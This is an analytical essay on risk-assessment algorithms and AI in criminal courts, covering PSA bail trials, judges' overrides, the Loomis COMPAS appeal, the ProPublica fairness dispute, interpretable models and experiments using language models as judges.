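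Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that PSA-only decisions are less accurate than human ones. For new arrests, this depends on how bad one considers each error. Let *w* be the harm of a needless bail decision divided by the harm of a release that leads to a new arrest. A decider's total loss is then

share of releases followed by a new arrest + *w* × share of needless bail decisions.

The data clearly favour the judge only if *w* is at least 1.78. If the two errors are equally bad, *w* is 1 and the result is ambiguous. An earlier, longer version of the article (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar threshold of 1.63 for missed court dates. For violent crime the threshold is only 0.35, so the data favour the judge even if a needless bail decision is considered much the lesser harm. The data did not favour the PSA alone at any value of *w* from 0.01 to 100.

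The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to the language model Llama3, which, like the PSA, recommended unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge imposed it. But Llama3 was released in 2024 and had no information from the hearing.

### Why the outcomes did not change

The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), covers all the cases and reaches a similar result. It found that the PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new arrest, 45% got a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. Most of the difference was a shift to bail of $500 or less. Yet 28% of defendants in the PSA group and 27% in the other group were arrested again before their cases ended, a difference that chance could easily explain.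 Missed court dates, violent crime and days in jail did not differ significantly between the groups either.

Griffin and colleagues give two likely reasons. The PSA was poor at ranking Dane County's defendants by risk, since people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones. Cash bail also had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, so even perfect predictions could have helped judges prevent misconduct in only about 5% of cases.

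The county expanded its use of the PSA before these results were available. A memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from January 3, 2020 the court would get the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody. The final report came four years later and found no harm from the PSA, but by then the county had long been using it without evidence that it helped.

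### Judges who overrule the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues asked whether judges improve on an algorithm when they override its recommendations. They studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended detention for the riskiest 16% of cases. Judges released more than half of those defendants and detained 12% of those the algorithm would have released.

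A judge may overrule the algorithm because she is willing to accept more risk, which is not an error of prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

They too had to deal with selective labels, because judges had jailed some of that 80%. They again used the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose that among defendants with low scores, judges who release 90% see misconduct in 15% of the cases they release, and judges who release 95% see it in 16%. Extending the line to a 100% release rate gives an estimated misconduct rate of 17% if the algorithm released the whole group. The researchers repeated this for many score cutoffs.

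On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better judges had similar politics and experience to the others, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way but differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. After a case in which someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more unrelated low-risk defendants.

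A court that wanted to let only the best judges overrule the algorithm would struggle to identify them, because most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise. The 10% figure estimates only how common such judges are.

### Why the studies point in different directions

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in how strict the deciders are. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well judges and the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. The Dane County analysis used the PSA's recommendations unadjusted, and the PSA recommended cash bail more often than the judge imposed it. A stricter decider will usually require cash bail needlessly more often, even if it ranks defendants equally well.

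Imai and colleagues report 9,855 first arrests in a second PSA trial, held in four Utah counties. The table gives the share of defendants released without cash bail, calculated from the counts and percentages in the two studies.

| Place | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA | PSA's recommendations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dane County | 75% | 74% | 64% |
| Utah counties | 18% | 24% | 65% |

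The PSA recommended release for almost the same share of defendants in both places. It looks harsh in Dane County and lenient in Utah because the judges differ. If researchers repeated the Dane County comparison in Utah, the PSA would probably make fewer needless bail decisions than the judges but release more people who are then arrested again.

The algorithms also differed in quality. The mid-Atlantic city built its own and updated it several times using data on local defendants, whereas the PSA uses the same scoring method everywhere. The PSA may rank people better in some places than others. In Utah, judges released some defendants without bail and without seeing the PSA. Within two years, 9.8% of those for whom the PSA had also recommended release were arrested again, compared with 17.4% of the rest.

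The judges also had different information. Dane County held live hearings with lawyers, while judges in the mid-Atlantic city generally decided from a written report before a video hearing of less than five minutes. Dane County's judge may have learned more that was useful beyond the risk score, but neither study tested this.

### Whether to replace one's judgement or add to it

These results are relevant to a philosophical dispute about how to treat an adviser who is more accurate than you are. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out two positions. According to preemptionism, which the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends for human authorities, you should let the adviser's answer replace your own reasons. According to the total evidence view, you should treat the answer as a strong reason and weigh it with your other reasons.

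Preemptionists argue that if the algorithm has been right more often than the judge, she is more likely to lose accuracy than gain it each time she departs from it. Giving her own opinion some weight, they say, brings back some of her errors.

Lange, a philosopher in Munich, prefers the total evidence view. Two of his reasons are that an adviser with a good record can still lack a fact that you have, and that someone who replaces her own reasons with an opaque output is left with no understanding of the case. He thinks people should defer to a reliable system by default, except when the case is outside the area where the system has been tested, there are signs of bias or repeated errors, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or they have evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

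In principle, a judge who gives every fact its proper weight should do at least as well as one who defers to the algorithm, because she can use facts it lacks. Suppose the algorithm puts a defendant's risk at 30%, and the judge learns that he has a confirmed place in drug treatment. If such places are half as common among defendants who go on to misbehave as among those who don't, his risk falls to about 18%. If out-of-state addresses are equally common in both groups, learning that he has one should not change the 30% estimate.

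Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city evidently gave the facts the wrong weight. Preemptionism would have been the better policy for them, and the track-record argument applies well to them. Lange's fourth exception would not have helped, because almost every judge had facts that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges could have cited the out-of-state address as new evidence in good faith. The exception would need a further condition to work in court, such as evidence that facts of this kind have improved predictions before.

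Dane County is a problem for preemptionism because nobody had shown that the PSA was more accurate than the judge. A judge who let the PSA replace her own judgement because of its reputation elsewhere would probably have demanded unnecessary bail more often. Lange's exceptions for untested areas and for signs of error cover this case, but a judge cannot know that they apply until somebody collects the local data.

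The total evidence view describes what an ideal judge would do, but a court has to write rules for the judges it has. It could tell judges to follow a locally tested score unless they can cite a reason from a short list, such as a place in a treatment programme, and then record how defendants behave when judges depart from the score. This would keep some of what the best 10% of judges add. It would also keep judges practised at assessing defendants, which would help them notice if the score became less reliable.

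### Who answers for an override

In a talk also titled *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Imai, 2025), Kosuke Imai, one of the researchers on the Dane County trial, suggests that human judges may be worth keeping even if they predict worse, because people may want to hold someone, rather than something, accountable. Dane County's judges can be held accountable in this sense because they may consult the PSA but need not follow it, as the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* confirms.

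An algorithm's recommendation can change how much blame a judge expects. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail decisions made with and without algorithmic recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. In one version of the paper, Albright says this fits the idea that recommendations make mistakes less damaging to judges by reducing their liability. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the algorithm also recommended release.

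Public pressure seems to have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual behaviour. Misconduct hardly changed, so accountability to voters made these judges more obedient to the algorithm without making their decisions noticeably more accurate.

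### What a prediction leaves out

Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm could have reduced either crime or jailing. It could not determine which of these New York should want, or in what mixture. As with a lender's cutoff, that depends on the relative cost of the two errors. In the Dane County formula, cash bail is the better choice when the defendant's risk *p* satisfies

*p* > *w* / (1 + *w*).

If releasing someone who is then arrested again is as bad as demanding cash bail needlessly, the cutoff for demanding bail is a 50% risk of a new arrest. A judge who demands bail at a 30% risk is implicitly treating the first error as more than twice as bad as the second. Two judges can agree on the 30% and still disagree about bail because they weigh the errors differently, and more accurate predictions would not settle their disagreement.

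Someone also has to choose which outcomes to predict. A missed court date may mean the defendant fled or forgot. A new arrest depends on where police patrol as well as on what people do, which is one reason the COMPAS score's error rates by race became so contentious. The PSA does not predict the harm jail does to the defendant, so that harm counts only if somebody considers it when setting the cutoff.

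Risk scores also don't measure how much bail would lower a defendant's risk. Suppose two defendants get the same score because each has a 30% risk of a new arrest if the judge releases them without bail. Cash bail would lower the risk to 10% for one and leave it at 30% for the other.

Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" based on four groups of defendants: the "safe", who would avoid a new arrest with or without bail; the "preventable", who would avoid one only with bail; the "hopeless", who would be arrested again with or without bail; and the "backlash" group, who would be arrested again only with bail. A court can then count bail for a safe defendant as worse than bail for a preventable one, even though neither is arrested again and the two decisions look equally successful in the records.

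Nobody has yet used this framework to build a triage score for courts. Researchers cannot observe what the same defendant would do both with and without bail, so they must assume that judges' decisions depend only on information the researchers also have. This assumption is plausible in Utah, where judges decided from paper files that the researchers obtained, but it would be harder to defend in Dane County, where judges also heard from people in the room.

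Several parties share the decision about how much risk to accept. Lawmakers determine which kinds of misconduct a judge may consider. Local officials choose the rules that turn the PSA's ratings into a recommendation. The judge can ignore the recommendation, and the Utah judges did so in more than half of cases. A defence lawyer can check the nine facts on the PSA printout, but the printout doesn't show how many needless bail decisions the county will accept to prevent one new arrest.

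## The COMPAS risk score and the Loomis sentencing appeal

A bail judge mainly has to predict what a defendant will do. A sentencing judge must also decide what the defendant deserves, which even a perfect prediction cannot settle. When Eric Loomis appealed against his prison sentence in Wisconsin, he objected that the judge had seen a COMPAS risk score that nobody in the courtroom could fully explain. His case is mainly a test of trustworthy reasoning as a ground for delegation. The state's Supreme Court replied largely that the judge had given other reasons for the sentence and could answer for it. Accuracy was a weak argument for using a secret score, because researchers later found that a model with two inputs predicted about as well.

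### The sentence

According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other charges but agreed that the judge could consider them at sentencing. Loomis faced up to seventeen and a half years, and Judge Scott Horne sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

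Before sentencing, Horne received a background report on Loomis that included a COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) assessment. Northpointe, now trading as equivant, designed COMPAS to help corrections staff place offenders and plan their treatment. The tool uses the offender's criminal file and an interview to rate three risks from 1 to 10: misconduct before trial, any new offence and a violent offence. It rated Loomis high-risk on all three.

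The background report included a caution that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor asked Horne to use them anyway. Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record on supervision and the risk scores, which he said suggested that Loomis was "extremely high risk to re-offend".

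### Trade secrecy, group data and gender

Defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and courts had already held that this right includes seeing the background report so that they can correct it. Northpointe treats the weights in COMPAS as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not correct a score without knowing how the company calculated it. The justices replied that he had seen the same assessment as the judge. They said he could check the 21 listed answers about his record, such as his 12 earlier arrests, and could argue from other evidence that the score was wrong.

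Loomis also argued that he was entitled to an individual sentence, whereas COMPAS predicts from the behaviour of groups. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed man with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence even if he has never been violent. The justices agreed that the score identifies high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, but thought that more information would help judges fit the sentence to the person. That seems right but incomplete. A judge who predicts from experience also compares the defendant with people she has seen before, but she can be asked which similarities she had in mind.

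Loomis's last objection was to the use of gender, though the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used it. The state said the tool compared each offender with others of the same sex, while Loomis believed it counted being male as a risk factor. The justices accepted either use because it made the predictions more accurate, and they found no proof that Horne had relied on gender. They did not rule on the constitutional right to equal protection because Loomis had not claimed a breach of it.

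Data from Broward County, Florida, support the Wisconsin justices' view that accounting for gender makes COMPAS more accurate. The county did not use the version of COMPAS made for women, and according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 47.5% of women with a high score were arrested again within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. If the same score meant a higher risk for men than for women, it would mislead a judge who read it the same way for both. Still, the justices approved the use of gender without knowing how COMPAS used it.

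### Why the judge was still the decider

In July 2016 the court upheld the sentence without dissent. The ruling lets a judge consider COMPAS when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision, or setting the conditions of supervision. The judge may not use the score to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely. The judge must also name other factors that independently support the sentence.

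Judge Horne said later that he had used COMPAS to corroborate his own findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged that sentence if Horne had never mentioned the score. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote in a separate opinion that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. The court thus saw COMPAS as an aid to the decision and Horne as the person responsible for it.

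The argument is reasonable for Loomis himself, but it makes a poor general rule. Courts need a score only if it sometimes changes a sentence, and the defendants whose sentences it changes need a way to challenge it. Requiring judges to have independent reasons does not identify those defendants. A judge undecided between probation and prison could choose prison because of a high score, then truthfully cite the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record. She may not know how much the score influenced her. A defendant who suspects that it did influence her must prove by clear and convincing evidence that she relied on something improper.

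The permitted uses are also hard to separate from the forbidden ones. Suppose a judge plans to imprison two burglars with similar records, but diverts one from prison because his risk score is low. The other goes to prison because his score is high, although the score was not supposed to determine that.

Other states had different rules on risk assessments. By 2016, Kentucky law required sentencing judges to consider an assessment if the background report contained one. Indiana's Supreme Court had approved such tools in 2010 for deciding how an offender serves a sentence, but not for setting its overall length. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017.

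### What the warnings let a defendant examine

The Wisconsin court required every background report with a COMPAS assessment to list the limits on its use and give five warnings. The first was that the developer, Northpointe, had invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors. The second was that the scores describe groups, and the third was that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk. The fourth was that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population and that such tools need constant updating. The fifth was that Northpointe did not develop COMPAS for sentencing.

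These warnings give a judge reasons to doubt the score but no way to correct it. A judge who sees an 8 for a Black defendant learns that it may be too high, but not whether 7 or 4 would be more accurate. The defendant can point out that he had 10 arrests, not 12, but he can't show whether the mistake affected his score. Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018), in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, argue that legitimate decision-making depends on people having both a rational basis for trust and a meaningful ability to exercise distrust. The Wisconsin warnings encourage distrust, but a judge can act on it only by giving the score less weight or ignoring it.

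The missing information matters because Horne used COMPAS as corroboration. According to Northpointe's guide, which the justices cited, the scores depend largely on criminal history. If so, the score mostly repeated what Horne already knew, and he counted Loomis's record twice. But *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) cites a partial reconstruction in which COMPAS did not seem to depend heavily on past crimes. In that case the score might have been separate evidence, but Horne could not have known what it was evidence of.

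The justices also had difficulty finding out how COMPAS worked. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that they had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers and got few answers. The court had also refused to let Northpointe file a brief, which she called a mistake: "The court needed all the help it could get." She would have required sentencing judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. A higher court could review that discussion, which it cannot do with a standard warning. However, the trial judge would first have to find out what the strengths and weaknesses were.

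A state can address one of the warnings by validating the secret score against what offenders later do. Results elsewhere were mixed. A 2012 New York study found satisfactory accuracy. In California, a 2007 review found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending, while a 2010 study found that its general score met the conventional standard but its violence score did not. Such studies test accuracy, so a tool can pass them without anyone learning what raises a defendant's score.

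### Error rates in Broward County

The news organisation ProPublica published its analysis of COMPAS in May 2016, two months before the Loomis ruling. It obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and checked whether police arrested each person again within two years. It counted scores of 5 or more as "higher risk". The table shows its results for the two largest racial groups.

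| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the third and fourth rows. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher-risk. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been labelled low-risk. Northpointe replied that the right test of fairness was the last row, which shows that a higher-risk label meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest whatever the defendant's race.

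ProPublica's work had faults, but they do not account for the gap. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how the reporters built their two-year dataset, which inflated the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it had little effect on the error rates in the table's third and fourth rows. ProPublica also used a regression, which does not affect the table, to argue that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score even after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later arrests. Rudin objects that this regression cannot show that COMPAS uses race, because the COMPAS formula seems to be nonlinear and ProPublica's model was linear.

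### Why the two fairness claims conflict

Both sides described the data correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a tool generally cannot satisfy both when one group has more new arrests than the other. Her proof uses an identity that holds for any group:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

The base rate (*p*) is the share of the group that is rearrested. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labelled high-risk who are rearrested. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of rearrested people who had been labelled low-risk. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people not rearrested who had been labelled high-risk.

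The identity follows from counting people. If the base rate is 50%, police rearrest 500 of 1,000 defendants. With an FNR of 40%, 300 of those 500 had a high-risk label. With a PPV of 60%, those 300 are 60% of everyone with the label, so another 200 defendants had the label but were not rearrested. Since 500 defendants in total were not rearrested, the FPR is 40%.

In a second group of 1,000 defendants, the base rate is 40% and the PPV and FNR are unchanged. Police rearrest 400 of them, 240 of whom had been labelled high-risk. The tool also gives that label to 160 of the 600 who are not rearrested, or about 27%. The label is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of future arrests. Yet defendants who are not rearrested are one and a half times as likely to be labelled high-risk if they belong to the first group.

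Better prediction narrows the gap in false positive rates but does not make the score fair by ProPublica's standard. If the PPV rose to 0.8 in both groups, the false positive rates would fall to 15% and 10%, and the first would still be 1.5 times the second. Leaving aside a tool that flags nobody who is later arrested, the conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool never gives a high-risk label to someone who is not later arrested.

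A court could equalise the false positive rates by missing more future arrests in one group. Chouldechova calculates that doing this in Broward County while keeping the high-risk label equally reliable for both groups would have meant rating about 70% of the Black defendants who were arrested again as low-risk, up from 28%. Or a court could equalise both error rates and accept a label that is less reliable in one group. In the example, an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 40% in both groups would give a PPV of 67% in one and 57% in the other. A court could do this by setting a separate cutoff for each race, but that would be hard to reconcile with a defendant's right not to have race count in his sentence.

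### Who has to justify the errors

Northpointe's measure helps a judge estimate how likely a defendant with a given score is to be arrested again. ProPublica's measure matters more to a defendant who would not have been arrested again, because it shows how often the tool mislabels people like him. More accurate data cannot determine which of these concerns should take priority.

The answer should depend partly on what happens to people labeled high-risk. If they get drug treatment or help finding work, a false positive may do little harm. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives them the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between Black and white defendants equals the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and a gap of 12 months,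 Black defendants who do not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who do not reoffend.

The bail formula for setting a cutoff applies here too. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender does from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much harm as wrongly labelling someone high-risk. Under the formula, a ratio of 2.6 would justify a high-risk label at about a 28% risk of reoffending, and a ratio of 15 at about 6%. The choice between those cutoffs could change how a large share of defendants are treated, and a company that keeps its scoring method secret should not make that choice for a court.

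The base rates are uncertain because they count arrests, not crimes. Chouldechova notes that American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably did reoffend. If police catch offenders from one group more often, a tool could look equally reliable for both groups when it isn't.

### Laypeople and a model with two inputs

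By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS labelled about 65% of defendants correctly. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested whether people without legal training could do as well. They recruited 400 people online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real Broward County defendants, with facts such as age, sex, current charge and number of earlier offences. On average, participants were right 62% of the time. Their pooled answers were right 67% of the time, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS (IEEE Spectrum, *Court Software No Better Than Mechanical Turk at Predicting Repeat Crime*). A simple model that used only age and number of prior convictions was also about as accurate as COMPAS.

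Dressel and Farid contrasted those two inputs with the 137 in COMPAS. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant called the contrast highly misleading, because most of the 137 items assess an offender's needs and play no part in the risk score. This corrects the description of COMPAS but does not affect the comparison of accuracy. *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* disputes the finding about people, arguing that the algorithm was more accurate than individuals and as accurate as a group of 20.

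*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that the finding that laypeople predict about as accurately as COMPAS depends on the conditions. Dressel and Farid had told participants after every case whether they were right, which judges seldom learn. They had also given participants only a few facts about each defendant, most of them useful, and nearly half of the defendants were arrested again. Under similar conditions, Lin and colleagues got almost the same result, with people correct in 64% of cases and COMPAS in 65%.

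The researchers then asked for predictions of violent crime, for which only 11% of the defendants were arrested again. COMPAS was right 89% of the time. People were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it, because they overestimated the risk even though they had been told the base rate. This comparison makes COMPAS look better than it is, since predicting that nobody would be arrested would also have been right 89% of the time.

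Ranking offenders by risk gives a better test. Using data from another state, Lin and colleagues gave people ten more facts about each offender, including details about work and drug use, but no feedback. The extra facts barely helped people, although they did help a standard statistical model. The half of offenders whom people ranked riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The figure was 74% for an established risk tool and 80% for the statistical model.

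So the claim that anyone can predict as well as an algorithm holds only in favourable conditions. The studies also provide little evidence about judges, because neither tested them. These limits don't affect the result for the two-input model. Lin and colleagues' models were also simple, and they generally matched or outperformed the commercial tools. A court that wants accurate predictions has good reason to use a formula, but it may not need one whose contents are hidden.

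### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin draws the practical conclusion that courts should replace secret or overly complex models with interpretable ones, which people can follow directly. Her main example is a model that a program called CORELS built from the Broward County data. The whole model fits in a few lines:

- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
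- Otherwise, if he or she is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if he or she has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The program searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ set to 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The resulting model made about as many errors of each kind as COMPAS. Loomis had 12 earlier arrests, so he would probably have met the condition of more than three prior offences. He would then have known exactly why the model classified him as a risk, and his lawyer could have argued that some of the arrests should not count or that his circumstances had changed.

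Rudin opposes many researchers' preference for keeping the complex model and adding a second one to explain it. She argues that the explanation cannot be entirely faithful, because if it were, the court could use it in place of the original. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the defendant can't tell whether his case is one of them. The explanatory model may also reach the same predictions as the original using different facts. Since race is correlated with age and criminal history in American data, it could reproduce many of the predictions from race even if the original never used race.

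Secrecy also makes it harder to combine a score with other evidence. The COMPAS score does not depend on how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. Typing errors are another danger. If staff enter 1% of answers wrongly, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 answers will contain a mistake. Fewer of these mistakes would matter if equivant is right that most answers do not affect the risk score. If only ten answers affect it, about 10% of questionnaires would contain a mistake in one of them.

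Her most important point about responsibility is that the company profits from the score without being accountable for individual predictions. A prisoner might serve extra years because of a typing error, while the company loses nothing. In a case like Loomis's, the company could check the score, but the judge, who cannot check it, is the one responsible for the sentence.

Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require sellers of opaque models to report how accurate an interpretable alternative is. Either rule would put pressure on Northpointe, which sells COMPAS. By Rudin's account, people could probably understand COMPAS if Northpointe published it; the model is opaque because of a business decision, not because crime is hard to predict.

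Defenders of secret models argue that companies may stop developing tools if they have to give them away. Rudin accepts that too broad a ban could have this effect, and suggests paying developers a lump sum. Others fear that defendants would game a published formula. Rudin answers that gaming usually exposes a badly designed measure. Her answer is persuasive for age and past convictions, which a defendant cannot change, but less so for interview questions about friends or drug use, where someone who knew the weights could lie.

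A more basic objection is that opaque models may find patterns that simple ones miss. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had never encountered a high-stakes problem that required a fully opaque model. Her evidence is strongest for data that fit in a table, and the bail research supports her there, since a points system predicted misconduct about as well as a complex model. She acknowledges that deep learning has major advantages with images, although she thinks designers can make parts of those models interpretable too. A court that wanted a tool to weigh witness statements or psychiatric reports could not assume that a few simple rules would work as well as an opaque model.

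An interpretable model does not necessarily reason well either. The first CORELS rule predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even those with no criminal record, but does not apply to women of the same age. The rule's use of gender, which Loomis objected to in COMPAS, is obvious. Because the model's error rates resemble those of COMPAS, publishing it would not resolve the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe. However, a judge who used it would have to tell a 19-year-old first offender that he counted as high-risk because of his age and sex, and a higher court could decide whether that reason was acceptable.

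## Language models tested as judges

A 19-year-old who reads the CORELS rules can see why they label him high-risk, but nothing his lawyer argues will change the label. A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can read the whole file and both sides' arguments and write reasons for a ruling, as a judge does. Having one judge cases is therefore the most direct test of whether a machine can supply trustworthy reasoning. In experiments, the best models have applied the law more consistently than federal judges. But the reasons a model writes may not be what produced its ruling, and nobody can fairly blame the model if the ruling is wrong.

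### A war-crimes appeal

The first of these experiments tested only people. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from an international war crimes tribunal. The case materials focused on one easily understood point of law. The researchers varied a weak precedent and legally irrelevant characteristics that made the defendant more or less sympathetic. Each judge saw one version of the case.

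Spamann and Klöhn's *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) compares 31 judges with 91 law students. Precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the lower court differed by 45% between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that precedent would matter more. The students behaved as the professors expected, responding to the law and not to sympathy.

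In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. As with the students, precedent strongly affected its rulings and sympathy did not. They then tried to make it behave more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it to consider sympathy. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

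The summary, which the language model Claude drafted and the researchers lightly edited, suggests that this strictness is embedded in the model's architecture. But the failure of prompts to change one model's strictness doesn't show that, because training could just as well be the cause. Later results also make it doubtful that all language models are strict.

### A car accident across state lines

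The other experiment used a more ordinary problem. Two people from the same state have a car accident in a different state, and the court has to choose which state's law applies. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide such a case. Some applied Wyoming's rule, which is to use the law of the place where the accident happened. Others applied South Dakota's looser standard, which is to use the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both parties lived. They also varied the accident's location (Kansas or Nebraska) and which party was more sympathetic, which made eight versions in all.

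Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech report on the study, gives these results:

| Decider | Chose the legally correct state's law |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

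A consistent mistake, rather than guessing, could produce a score close to the judges' 52%. Someone who always applied the law of the accident state would be right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota case, scoring 50%. Klerman and Spamann report, in a summary published by Lutzi (2023) as *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, that judges who were supposed to apply the South Dakota standard did tend to choose the law of the accident state. In two of the four Wyoming versions, every judge followed the rule, according to *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French account of the GPT-5 study. But the 61 judges were spread over eight versions, so each version had only seven or eight.

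Sympathy had no significant effect on either the judges or GPT-5, although the judges somewhat favoured plaintiffs in general.

GPT-5's perfect score under the South Dakota standard means it agreed with the researchers' reading of an open-ended test. If that reading were wrong, the model would be wrong every time. When judges disagree, their conflicting rulings can at least prompt a higher court to settle the question.

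Neither experiment asked anyone to choose a sentence, which is harder to score because no one knows the right answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the average of judges' sentences as its benchmark and found that every model it tested came closer to that average than the judges themselves did. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds. Suppose three judges choose two, four and six years. Their average is four, and their sentences differ from it by 1.3 years on average. A model that chose five years would differ by only one year, but five years might still be the wrong sentence. If all three judges are too harsh on some kind of defendant, a model that matches their average is too harsh as well. Such a model would, however, make sentences depend less on which judge a defendant gets.

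### Whether a judge should be this strict

Posner and Saran regard the judges' apparent weakness as a strength, because people can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result. In *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025), Norton and Rapoport, a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, quote Posner and Saran's further argument that a model that decides like the students must be worse than the professionals, unless students make better judges. This assumes that judges are better than students in every way they differ. Judges may well be better overall but worse at ignoring what a defendant is like.

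Judges have strong reasons to apply criminal law strictly. People need to know in advance what courts will punish, and two people who did the same thing should get the same treatment. Judges also tend to sympathize with defendants who are articulate or who remind them of themselves. But legislators cannot foresee every case. Suppose a statute adds five years for carrying a weapon during a theft, and a hungry man steals bread with a penknife on his key ring. A strict judge would add the five years, but many people would want the judge to look for a way to avoid it.

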